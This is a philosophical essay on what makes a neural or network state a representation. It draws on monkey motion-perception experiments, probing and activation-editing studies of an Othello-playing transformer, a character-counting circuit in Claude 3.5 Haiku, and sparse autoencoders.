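This conclusion fits the dots task quite well, since it is the monkey that gains by choosing the right light. But treating the whole monkey as the consumer could blur the difference between MT and LIP, which are both inside it. We can keep the difference by asking which internal states the monkey's success depends on. Butlin's answer is similar, because his condition requires only separate mechanisms for responding to the signal and for producing the behaviour. The muscles and nerve cells that move a monkey's eyes can do so without any moving dots, so the signals in MT meet the condition wherever their consumer is between those two mechanisms, even if it is spread over many areas.

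The neuroscientist György Buzsáki went further and made readers part of the definition of a neural signal. Neuroscientists have long supposed that neurons work in cell assemblies, groups that fire together. But so many neurons are active at once that an observer could pick out almost any group and call it an assembly. In 2010 Buzsáki proposed identifying assemblies by their effects on a reader. A neuron adds up the inputs that arrive within roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds. If a set of cells fires within that time and together makes the reader respond, the set is an assembly for that reader. The same cells firing over half a second might not be one, even if a researcher's decoder could make excellent use of their activity.

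This definition would exclude much of what decoders find, without relying on a researcher's choice of task. But it only identifies which cells act together, not what their activity is about. A reader in Buzsáki's sense can be as simple as the powder in a flintlock, which responds to a spark. Philosophers who want to explain content still have to add something about the reader's function or success.

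Romain Brette, another neuroscientist, thinks that talk of neural codes leads researchers to forget the reader. They typically vary one property, such as the direction in which dots move, keep everything else the same, plot how a cell responds, and say that the cell encodes direction. But an MT cell also responds to speed and to how many of the dots move together. It might fire 30 times a second when many dots move at an angle to its preferred direction, or when fewer dots move exactly in that direction. The experimenter knows which display was on the screen, but the rest of the brain has only the firing to go by. In a 2019 article, Brette argued that such a "code" is a code only given facts about the experiment that no neuron has. He prefers to treat neural firing as events that cause other events rather than as messages.

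This is a good objection to reading the content of a signal off a graph of one cell's responses, but it is less damaging to the explanation of the dots task, because a reader can compare cells. As Fetsch and colleagues explain, a reader that subtracts the firing of cells that prefer one direction from the firing of cells that prefer the opposite direction gets a quantity proportional to the weight of evidence for one direction over the other. Anything that raises the firing of both groups equally cancels out. The comparison does not remove every ambiguity, but it uses only signals available inside the brain. When the stimulation experiments changed one side of the comparison, the monkeys' choices shifted as the explanation predicts.

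Errors can also arise in the reader when the signal is accurate. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, and suggest it as another way to describe people who reach to the wrong side while wearing prism glasses. Their visual systems may still have good information about where things are, but the systems that control the arm have not learned to use it with the glasses on. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT, by contrast, the signal was wrong and the reader responded to it as usual. If Fetsch and colleagues are right, their monkeys' brains eventually changed how they read MT to allow for a signal that had become unreliable.

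### Is the content only a gloss?

Frances Egan, who used the adding device to separate vehicles from contents, thinks that a scientific theory of the brain needs to describe what the brain computes, such as one number minus another, added up over time, but doesn't need contents such as "motion to the left". A circuit that compared sounds from two sides could compute the same thing. She thinks researchers mention motion to explain how the computation helps a monkey to see. On her view, the content is a gloss, which makes the theory easier to understand and connects it to the researchers' original question, but isn't part of the theory.

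Egan's view would make the dispute about the frog much less troubling, because the content could depend on what a scientist wanted to explain. But a gloss on an MT column would still have to fit what its cells respond to and what their activity does, so the content wouldn't be arbitrary.

In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo classes Egan's view and some of his own work as content pragmatism, which gives up trying to find natural facts that determine content. But he also argues that we can say what a system computes without first deciding what its states represent. On the theory he favours, a system computes something if it has the function of doing so, which excludes the many physical systems that merely happen to fit a mathematical description. He hopes to use facts about computation to explain representation, reversing the traditional order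 of explanation.

Elsewhere Coelho Mollo defends a position between Egan's and full realism, which he calls deflationary realism. Scientists understand public representations, such as maps and signs, because they can see people make and read them. They apply the same model to the brain, where it fits some features and distorts others, much as a physicist's model of a frictionless slope leaves out friction but still describes real slopes. MT, for example, does have states that follow the motion of the dots and guide the monkey's choice. But the model also suggests a separate reader that inspects those states, and the connections between LIP and the superior colliculus look rather unlike such a reader.

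A realist can object that this still concedes too much. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and so have as much reason to believe in representations as in neurons. The paired columns in MT seem to support this argument. A researcher who knows only which directions the two columns stand for can predict that moving the electrode a quarter of a millimetre will reverse its effect on the monkey's choices.

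Egan could reply that the prediction requires only the directions to which the cells respond and the connections between the cells and the eyes. But trainers gave the monkey a drink only when its choice matched the motion of the dots, so activity in MT presumably came to guide its choices in this task because that activity matched the motion. When a current breaks the match, the monkey loses its drink, whether or not researchers mention it. The realist therefore seems to be right that the difference between a correct and an incorrect signal in MT is real. Egan's view is more convincing about the exact content, because these experiments don't determine whether a column stands for moving dots, a moving surface or movement across the retina, and scientists may well choose the description that suits their question.

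Scientists are less sure about the word "representation" than their papers suggest. In 2023 Luis Favela and Edouard Machery published a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. The survey described cases in which part of a brain responds to a stimulus, and asked whether it was apt to say, among other things, that the activity represents the stimulus, carries information about it or is about it. Respondents were often uncertain whether to call the activity a representation, and preferred to say that the stimulus caused it. Answers differed little between disciplines. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists may need to reform the concept or stop using it.

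The answers are also what we might expect from people who think that representing something involves more than responding to it. A careful scientist who knows only that some cells fire when dots move should hesitate to say they represent motion, because cells in LIP fire then as well as cells in MT. Reforming the word might therefore only require asking researchers who write that an area represents motion to state whether they decoded the motion from it or changed its activity and saw the animal's judgement change.

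## A network trained on Othello moves

Researchers can read every internal state of an artificial network, change any of them exactly, and run the same input again, whereas neuroscientists can record or silence only the cells that their electrodes and drugs reach. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used this advantage to find out whether a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had come to contain a representation of the board.

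Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. The legal moves therefore depend on where the discs of each colour are. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" doesn't include each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times since the disc was placed.

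The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models. It turned each move into a list of 512 numbers, which eight layers updated one after another, drawing on the numbers for earlier moves. These temporary numbers are called the network's activations. The network used the last layer's output to calculate a probability for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move (the four in the centre are full from the start). Training started from random weights and adjusted them to raise the probability the network gave to the move that came next in each game. The input did not include the rules or the layout of the board, not even the fact that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

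Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top-rated move was illegal 5.17% of the time in the championship version and 0.01% in the random-games version, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a network on games that never began with C5, one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On ordinary games, its top-rated move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been looking up memorised games as Block's machine looks up conversations.

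### Reading the board

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the network trained on random games and 9.4% on the one trained on championship games, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

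A probe with a low error rate may be working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The input already carries complete information about the board, because anyone who knows the rules can replay the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules in its own training and compute the colours itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about Li's more complex probes. The untrained network partly answers this doubt, because its activations also carry traces of the moves, yet the same kind of probe fails there. But training might have made the record of moves easier for a probe to use without the network computing any changes of colour.

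Labelling the discs differently removed most of this doubt. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, while linear probes for black and white had been right only about 75% of the time on the same network.

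A little algebra explains the gap. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. A linear probe that could use only these two numbers would calculate am + bt + c and answer "black" if the result was positive. The two black cases require

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

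and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both, even though m and t together determine the colour. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better than black and white, because the same arrangement of own and opposing discs makes a move legal whichever colour is playing. (The words do not imply that the network takes a side, since it predicts both players' moves.) Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our own categories onto a network, and the first linear probes are a good example of that mistake.

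*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the same network against a stricter baseline, the accuracy someone could reach by predicting the board from where players had placed discs and ignoring every change of colour. The published figures imply that this baseline is a little over 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white was right for only 74.5%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right for 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The probe only computes a weighted sum, which is far too simple to follow captures through a whole game, so the network must have done most of the tracking.

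Other networks have given similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned similar features. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on variants of Othello with altered rules or scrambled names for the squares. Linear probes could identify which squares were the player's own, the opponent's or empty in every variant, though less accurately when one network had learned several variants at once.

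### Changing the board

These results could all hold even if the network didn't use its information about the board, just as a monkey may not use the decision signals in its LIP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to an eavesdropper on a game of Othello that calls out legal moves and turns out to keep two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the board. To test whether the eavesdropper uses the grid, one could swap a seed for one of the other sort and see whether the next call changes.

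In a row of three squares, black has a disc on the first, white has one on the second, and the third is empty. It is black's turn, so black may play on the third square and trap the white disc. Suppose, as in a simplified example from Goldstein and Levinstein, that a network has one number for each square: 1 for black, 0 for empty and −1 for white. The row is then (1, −1, 0). A researcher changes the middle number to 1, so the numbers no longer represent the white disc that made the move legal. The later layers of one network work out the legal moves from these numbers, while those of another ignore the numbers and use the list of moves.

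| | Later layers use the numbers | Later layers ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's reading of the middle square before the edit | White | White |
| Prediction before the edit | Third square is legal | Third square is legal |
| Probe's reading after the edit | Black | Black |
| Prediction after the edit | Third square is illegal | Third square is legal |

The probe can't distinguish the two networks, but the edit can.

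Li and colleagues did this to the real network in 1,000 positions. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one chosen square as a different colour, and compared the network's most likely moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error, they found an average of 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

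They repeated the test with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because no list of legal moves leads to these boards, this result is stronger evidence that an edit doesn't work just by making the activations resemble those for some other list of moves.

The edit had to cover several layers. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour, presumably by recomputing it from the moves. An experimenter who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network does not use the board, much as someone who silenced too little of a monkey's brain might miss what the silenced part does.

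Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added their probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. The later layers therefore respond to much the same direction that the probe reads.

These effects are far more specific than the effects of damage. Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to measure how much each contributes to a given prediction. In the random-games network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the predicted move legal. In the championship network, many others mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about good play. Changing one square also changes a whole set of predicted moves together, which no single state in Block's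 table could do.

But the network doesn't depend on its representation of the board alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network had all the legal moves right. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often had the legal moves right at the earlier layer. Few squares are empty by then and most of those may be legal, so a cruder method could be good enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network apparently has more than one way to find legal moves late in the game, including one that uses the board representation.

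### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out what experiments like these would have to establish. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could at least in principle misrepresent the property.

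Harding takes a successful probe to establish the first criterion. To test the second, an experimenter removes the information, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and requires the edit to reduce the information available to every plausible stand-in. A plausible stand-in has to be successful and simple, which usually means linear and no larger than necessary. The same activations may carry other information, so probes for other properties should still work after the edit. In the Othello network, an edit to E6 should preserve the information about the other 63 squares. It probably does, since the network's predictions would be unlikely to fit the altered board so well if the edit had scrambled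 the information about neighbouring squares.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to be a representation, and takes no position on whether they are necessary. The first is that the state carries information about some feature. The second is that the system can exploit this information. The third is that exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The fourth is that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

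| Finding | Harding's criterion | Yetman's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes read the board | Information | Information and exploitability |
| Predictions stay legal in unfamiliar games | | Behaviour |
| Edits change the predictions to match | Use | Behaviour and role |
| After an edit, the predictions fit a board that differs from the real one | Misrepresentation | |

The random-games network does well on both lists. Harding's account of error applies directly to the last row. An activation is incorrect if the later part of the system, using it in the normal way, processes the input as though the input had a property it lacks. If E6 is white in the game and an edit makes it "black" in the activations, the later layers predict moves as though E6 were black.

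Yetman deliberately leaves out misrepresentation, which Harding includes because researchers want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman objects that accuracy alone explains neither, because the result also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still work for a driver who stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

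The map examples are convincing about explanation, but they don't show that a representation could be incapable of error. Harding requires only that error be possible, and says that it usually makes performance worse. We can call the second map mostly wrong only because it has contents that don't fit the city. The point about knowledge is even weaker, because someone who knows where the bus stops has a belief that would be false if the stop had moved.

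The disagreement makes little difference to the Othello network, which meets the criterion anyway. It matters more for deciding what a state is about, because a state carries information about many things, and researchers who must say what would make it wrong have to choose among them. Neither Yetman's list of conditions nor Harding's is very strict. Vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, seems to meet all of Yetman's, and it would also meet Harding's if releasing it at the wrong time counts as an error.

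The Othello states differ from the hormone because the later layers combine them. Whether C4 is legal may depend on the states for several other squares in a line, and the state for any one square is relevant to many possible moves. In this respect the states are more like the record of the position in Cummins's program CHESS than like a chemical signal. It is less clear that they form a structural representation. Li and colleagues found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares were arranged somewhat like the board itself, but no experiment has tested whether the network uses that arrangement.

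### Many local rules

The network has to work out the whole board afresh from the list of moves every time, although the term "world model" suggests a small copy of the board that it updates after each move. A transformer of this size can't work that way because, once the later layers have worked out the board after one move, the early layers have no access to the result when they process the next. As Nanda and colleagues note, updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as a game has moves, which is up to 60, and this network has eight.

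In 2024, researchers examined the random-games network neuron by neuron and found one that roughly follows this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The neuron doesn't apply this rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong answer in some positions, which later layers have to correct. Other neurons respond to a few local arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal, and some mainly respond to how far the game has gone. The researchers saw no sharp boundary between working out the board and working out the moves. Their best guess was that the network relies on a large collection of independent local rules, although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a general procedure.

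This evidence counts more against a single method for computing the board than against a representation of it, although on the most deflationary reading the network has only many local rules and no model of the board. The rules all give their results in the same code, which marks each square as the player's own, the opponent's or empty, and the neurons that recognise legal moves respond to that code. Animals' senses also rely on rules of thumb, and a frog's signal can be about its food even if the frog has no general method for recognising insects. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which searches for neurons that follow such rules, still describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using the model to predict legal moves.

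The network does seem to lack a representation of the rules of Othello. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move captured. Subtracting it reduced errors, measured against the board without that capture, from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network also uses a representation of which discs have changed colour. But no one has found a state that means "trapped discs change colour". The network conforms to that rule much as Smith's arithmetic unit conforms to the laws of arithmetic.

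### Tests of behaviour

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a good model than they appear. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random doesn't track the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards can also allow the same next move and the same hundred moves after it.

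They therefore devised two tests that cover moves further ahead. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different lists of moves that lead to the same board. The distinction test uses lists that lead to different boards, and checks whether the network identifies which continuations are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes. In a further test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's move with another legal one and checked whether the network could still finish the game without an illegal move.

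| | Random-games network | Championship network |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games completed legally, no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Games completed legally, 10% of moves replaced at random | 97% | 5% |

The network trained on random games behaves almost exactly as a system with a correct internal board would, but the network trained on championship games does not, even though probes could read about 90% of the squares correctly from it.

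The network's score of zero for compression is a little harsh. A pair of lists fails if any of 30 sampled continuations contains a move that the network gives less than a 1% chance after the second list, and a network that imitates experts will often give poor but legal moves about that probability. The result with replaced moves is harder to dismiss, because the network then played illegal moves. The replacements led to positions that experts rarely reach, and what the network had learned did not extend to them.

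Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on routes through Manhattan. One learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections. Nearly all of its next turns were possible, 97% of its routes were the shortest available, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 on compression, and with detours at 1% of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. Some of Tolman's rats handled a detour better than this network did. A network trained on random walks coped much better with detours, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes still included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

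These tests measure only behaviour, so they bear on whether a network represents the board in the sense that an arithmetic unit represents arithmetic. They can't show by themselves that it contains a representation, just as a rat's new routes can't show that it has a map. Yetman imagines a driver who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might be using a map, or she might be turning right whenever she can. We need the edits to the random-games network's activations to decide between such explanations of its behaviour, and for that network the edits and the behavioural tests support the same conclusion.

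In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other researchers trained Othello networks further on small sets of randomly generated answers, then examined what answers the networks gave for new games. A network that relied on the board in learning the new task should tend to give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The Othello networks did this poorly, even though nearly all their Othello moves were legal.

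This doesn't undermine the editing experiments, which concern the task the network learned first. The later layers used the board to find legal moves, and a little further training wouldn't necessarily connect it to anything else. But it does affect a disagreement between Yetman and Harding, who ties a representation to a particular task. Yetman considers this too narrow, because someone with a map of Toronto should be able to use it to get from any point in the city to any other. The Othello network seems closer to Harding's description. It has states that stand for the board when it predicts moves, but there is little sign that it can use them for much else.

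### Training as a source of function

On Millikan's theory, the state for E6 has content only if it has a function, and it can get a function only from its history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living person. This "Swampman" would walk and talk as the person did, but nothing in him would have evolved or been learned. On a theory that derives content from evolution, his internal states would be about nothing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the example to ask what kind of history a machine would need for its states to have content.

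Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But they can acquire it once he starts to learn from his surroundings and settles into ways of acting that work.

The Swampman thought experiment can be adapted to the Othello network. Suppose a computer picks random weights that happen to match the trained network's exactly. The resulting network would predict the same moves and respond in the same way to every edit, so it would immediately meet Yetman's four conditions. On Shea's view, its states would have no settled content until some process of learning had kept them in place because they worked. Someone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to prefer conditions like Yetman's, which do not mention history.

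Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives the actual network the right kind of history. Early in training, some state may have matched the disc on E6 only slightly better than chance. If the predictions improved when later layers relied on that state more, training strengthened the connection. The state would then have come to control the predictions because it matched the disc, just as the state in Dretske's rat came to control the lever because it matched the red light. Training adjusts a single network rather than breeding from a population, so it is closer to learning than to evolution, but on Shea's account learning is enough.

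A function also requires a standard of success, and for this network the standard isn't winning. Each move in the random games was equally likely to be any legal one, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Suppose there are eight. The network's average error, in the measure that training reduces, is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now suppose the network has one disc wrong, so that it gives a legal move only a 1% chance and spreads the other 99% equally over the remaining seven and one illegal move. Each of those gets 12.4%, and the average error becomes

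(7/8) × log₂(1/0.124) + (1/8) × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 2.64 + 0.83 = 3.47 bits

Getting the disc wrong adds nearly half a bit to the network's loss. Training reduces such losses over millions of games, so it favours states that match the discs that determine which moves are legal. The championship network succeeds by predicting an expert's moves, so its states may have the function of tracking other things, such as which player has the stronger position.

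This still leaves two possible contents for the E6 state. It might be about a disc on a board, or about the input, meaning roughly "this is a list of moves after which E6 belongs to the player about to move". Harding sets this question aside by treating the properties a network represents as properties of its inputs. In the random games, which a program generated without a physical board, the list and the rules fix the position, so the two contents are always either both true or both false.

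In a championship game, the two readings can disagree. If a scorekeeper writes down the wrong square for one move, the network's state may match the list of moves but not the board in front of the players. On Harding's reading the state is then correct, while on the other it misrepresents the game. A consumer theory favours the second reading, because the experts go on to play moves that suit the real board, and a network whose states matched that board would predict those moves better.

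## A language model that counts characters to break lines

The state for E6 in the Othello network might be about a disc on a board or only about a list of moves. This doubt matters less when a language model predicts line breaks, because the lines are in its input. Many of the emails, court rulings and computer programs that such models learn from have lines of limited width. If the Gettysburg Address is set with at most 40 characters to a line, its fourth line is "dedicated to the proposition that all", which has 37. Adding a space and the next word, "men", would make 41, so the line breaks before "men".

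The model's input consists of tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. It does not include any of these lengths. The number for "men", for example, does not show that the word has three letters. To predict the break, the model needs some equivalent of the number of characters so far, the width of the lines in this text, and the length of a word it has not yet produced. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, computes and combines these quantities.

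### A shared running total

In a transformer, each token has a vector, or list of numbers, and every layer adds vectors to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Some of the added vectors come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and others from blocks of neurons that work on one token at a time. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the view of the stream as a channel through which the layers communicate.

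Suppose the stream had only two numbers, both starting at zero. One component passes on the number 5 by writing it along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which adds (3, 4). Another passes on the number 10 by writing it along (0.8, −0.6), which adds (8, −6). The stream is now (11, −2), in which neither 5 nor 10 appears. But a later component can recover the 5 by multiplying the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and adding the results, which gives 6.6 − 1.6 = 5. A component that uses 0.8 and −0.6 instead gets 8.8 + 1.2 = 10. The two numbers don't interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles.

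The component that writes the 5 is a producer, and the one that recovers it is a consumer. They match because training adjusted the writing and the reading together. *Talking Heads* describes such channels in real language models, where early layers write into small sets of directions that later layers read from. But most components both read and write, and any number of later components can read the same direction. Each component can only help the whole model predict the next token and, like Cao's neurons, gains nothing by itself.

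### A curve of counts

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly. The researchers then averaged its activations over all tokens that were the same number of characters from the last break, which gave 150 vectors, one for each count.

A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly after the second layer (its R², the share of the variation it explained, was 0.985), so the information is present there. But the averages lie on a twisting curve, and describing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count as one number that grows along the line, although the probe's result alone might have suggested that it does.

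The model estimates the character count rather than counting characters one by one. Several attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the last line break, and then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, the heads multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct the result if the recent tokens were unusually long or short. Five of these heads together estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

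The researchers also found ten features, directions in the activations that each become active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At most counts, about two features are active. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which become active in a similar overlapping sequence as a rat runs along a straight track. The ranges widen as the count goes up, much as animals' sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers. As with place cells, responding in this way does not make the features parts of a map.

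### Comparing the count with the width

The model's use of the count is better evidence that the count works like a map. Each line-break token has a separate state for the width of the line it ended, and these states lie on their own curve. How much an attention head draws on an earlier token depends on a comparison between a vector from the current token and one from the earlier token. The head multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, as the readers did in the two-number example. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other before this comparison.

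A simplified version uses a circle. Let a count of i be the point at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k the point at 2k degrees. A head that rotates the count by another 10 degrees and then compares the two points gets

cos(2(k − i − 5)°)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 90 characters wide. The extra dimensions make the comparison possible. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head would get their product, which keeps growing along the line and has no peak near the end.

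A plain circle would still be too coarse, because the result with six characters remaining is 0.9994, almost the same as with five. More dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which separates neighbouring counts. The model also uses several boundary heads with different rotations. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two.

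These heads meet Shea's requirement for a structural representation, which the vervet monkeys' calls do not. The distance between two states corresponds to the number of characters left, and a later part of the system uses that distance to make a single decision. The evidence of such use is still indirect for the rat's place cells, but researchers can see the comparison in the language model's weights.

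The last step compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. The model represents them in directions nearly at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not. In the Gettysburg line, three characters remain and "men" needs four. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

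### Changing the count, and miscounting

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers first removed the curve's directions from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the model's count. In one test passage with lines of up to 50 characters, the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word needed ten more, so the model predicted a break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a break, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. The state therefore meets Harding's criteria of information and use, and the remaining criterion is the possibility of error.

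The model does make errors of a suitable kind. Diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, use the string "@@" as a marker, and it can make sense to measure a line from this marker instead of from the last line break. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most lowered the probability of a break only moderately, but a few, mainly strings found in code, lowered it a great deal. Strings that received more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more.

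Whether this is misrepresentation depends on what the affected state represents. If it represents whatever normally causes it, it means "this many characters since a line break or an @@", so it is correct even in prose. This is the disjunction problem again. On a consumer theory, the same state can be true in a diff and false in prose. The boundary heads helped the model during training when the lengths they compared matched the number of characters that counted towards the width limit. Those characters may start at the marker in a diff, but they start at the line break in prose.

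Someone who prefers Neander's approach could reply that the heads respond only to markers and token lengths, and do so correctly here, just as the frog's eye responds correctly to a pellet. But it is hard to explain why the model has heads with different rotations without saying that they measure how much of the line is left. So the content that the consumer theory assigns seems the better choice.

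A wrong prediction could also come from misuse, in which a later part of the system misreads a correct signal. The evidence suggests instead that the signal itself is wrong, because the distracted heads are among those that measure lengths. This could be tested directly by checking whether the states for count and width are wrong after the "@@".

The everyday errors are harder to classify. Probes that read the count are typically off by about five characters, which suggests that the state is imprecise. If the state means an exact number, an estimate of 44 is false when the true count is 42, but it is true if the state means "about 43". Training penalises an error only if it affects a prediction. An error of five characters makes no difference in the middle of a long line. In the Gettysburg line, a count of 36 instead of 37 would let "men" fit.

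### Separate features or one curve?

The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same activations, and it is not obvious which of them identifies the vehicle. The answer depends partly on how researchers find features.

A stream of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, and a stream of several thousand numbers has room for only several thousand. Language models seem to represent many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. For example, two numbers can carry three messages along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If a component writes a 1 along the first direction, the three readers get 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the right one responds if readers ignore negative results. But if components write a 1 along each of the first two directions at once, their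 two readers each get only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few of the properties occur together.

Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To recover the separate directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′f + b′

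Here f lists how active each dictionary entry is, and σ sets most of these values to zero. The columns of W′ are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λS(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty for using many entries at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label, such as "Einstein". The features in the counting study came from a related method with a dictionary of ten million entries.

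The penalty can produce entries that the network itself does not use. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, uses two entries to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but if S counts active entries, the penalty is half as large for the larger dictionary, so training favours it.

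In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that this happens in practice. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's entries, and it split many of them into parts. The entry for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

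The entries aren't unique either. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported hidden redundancy among features, and features that mix several meanings.

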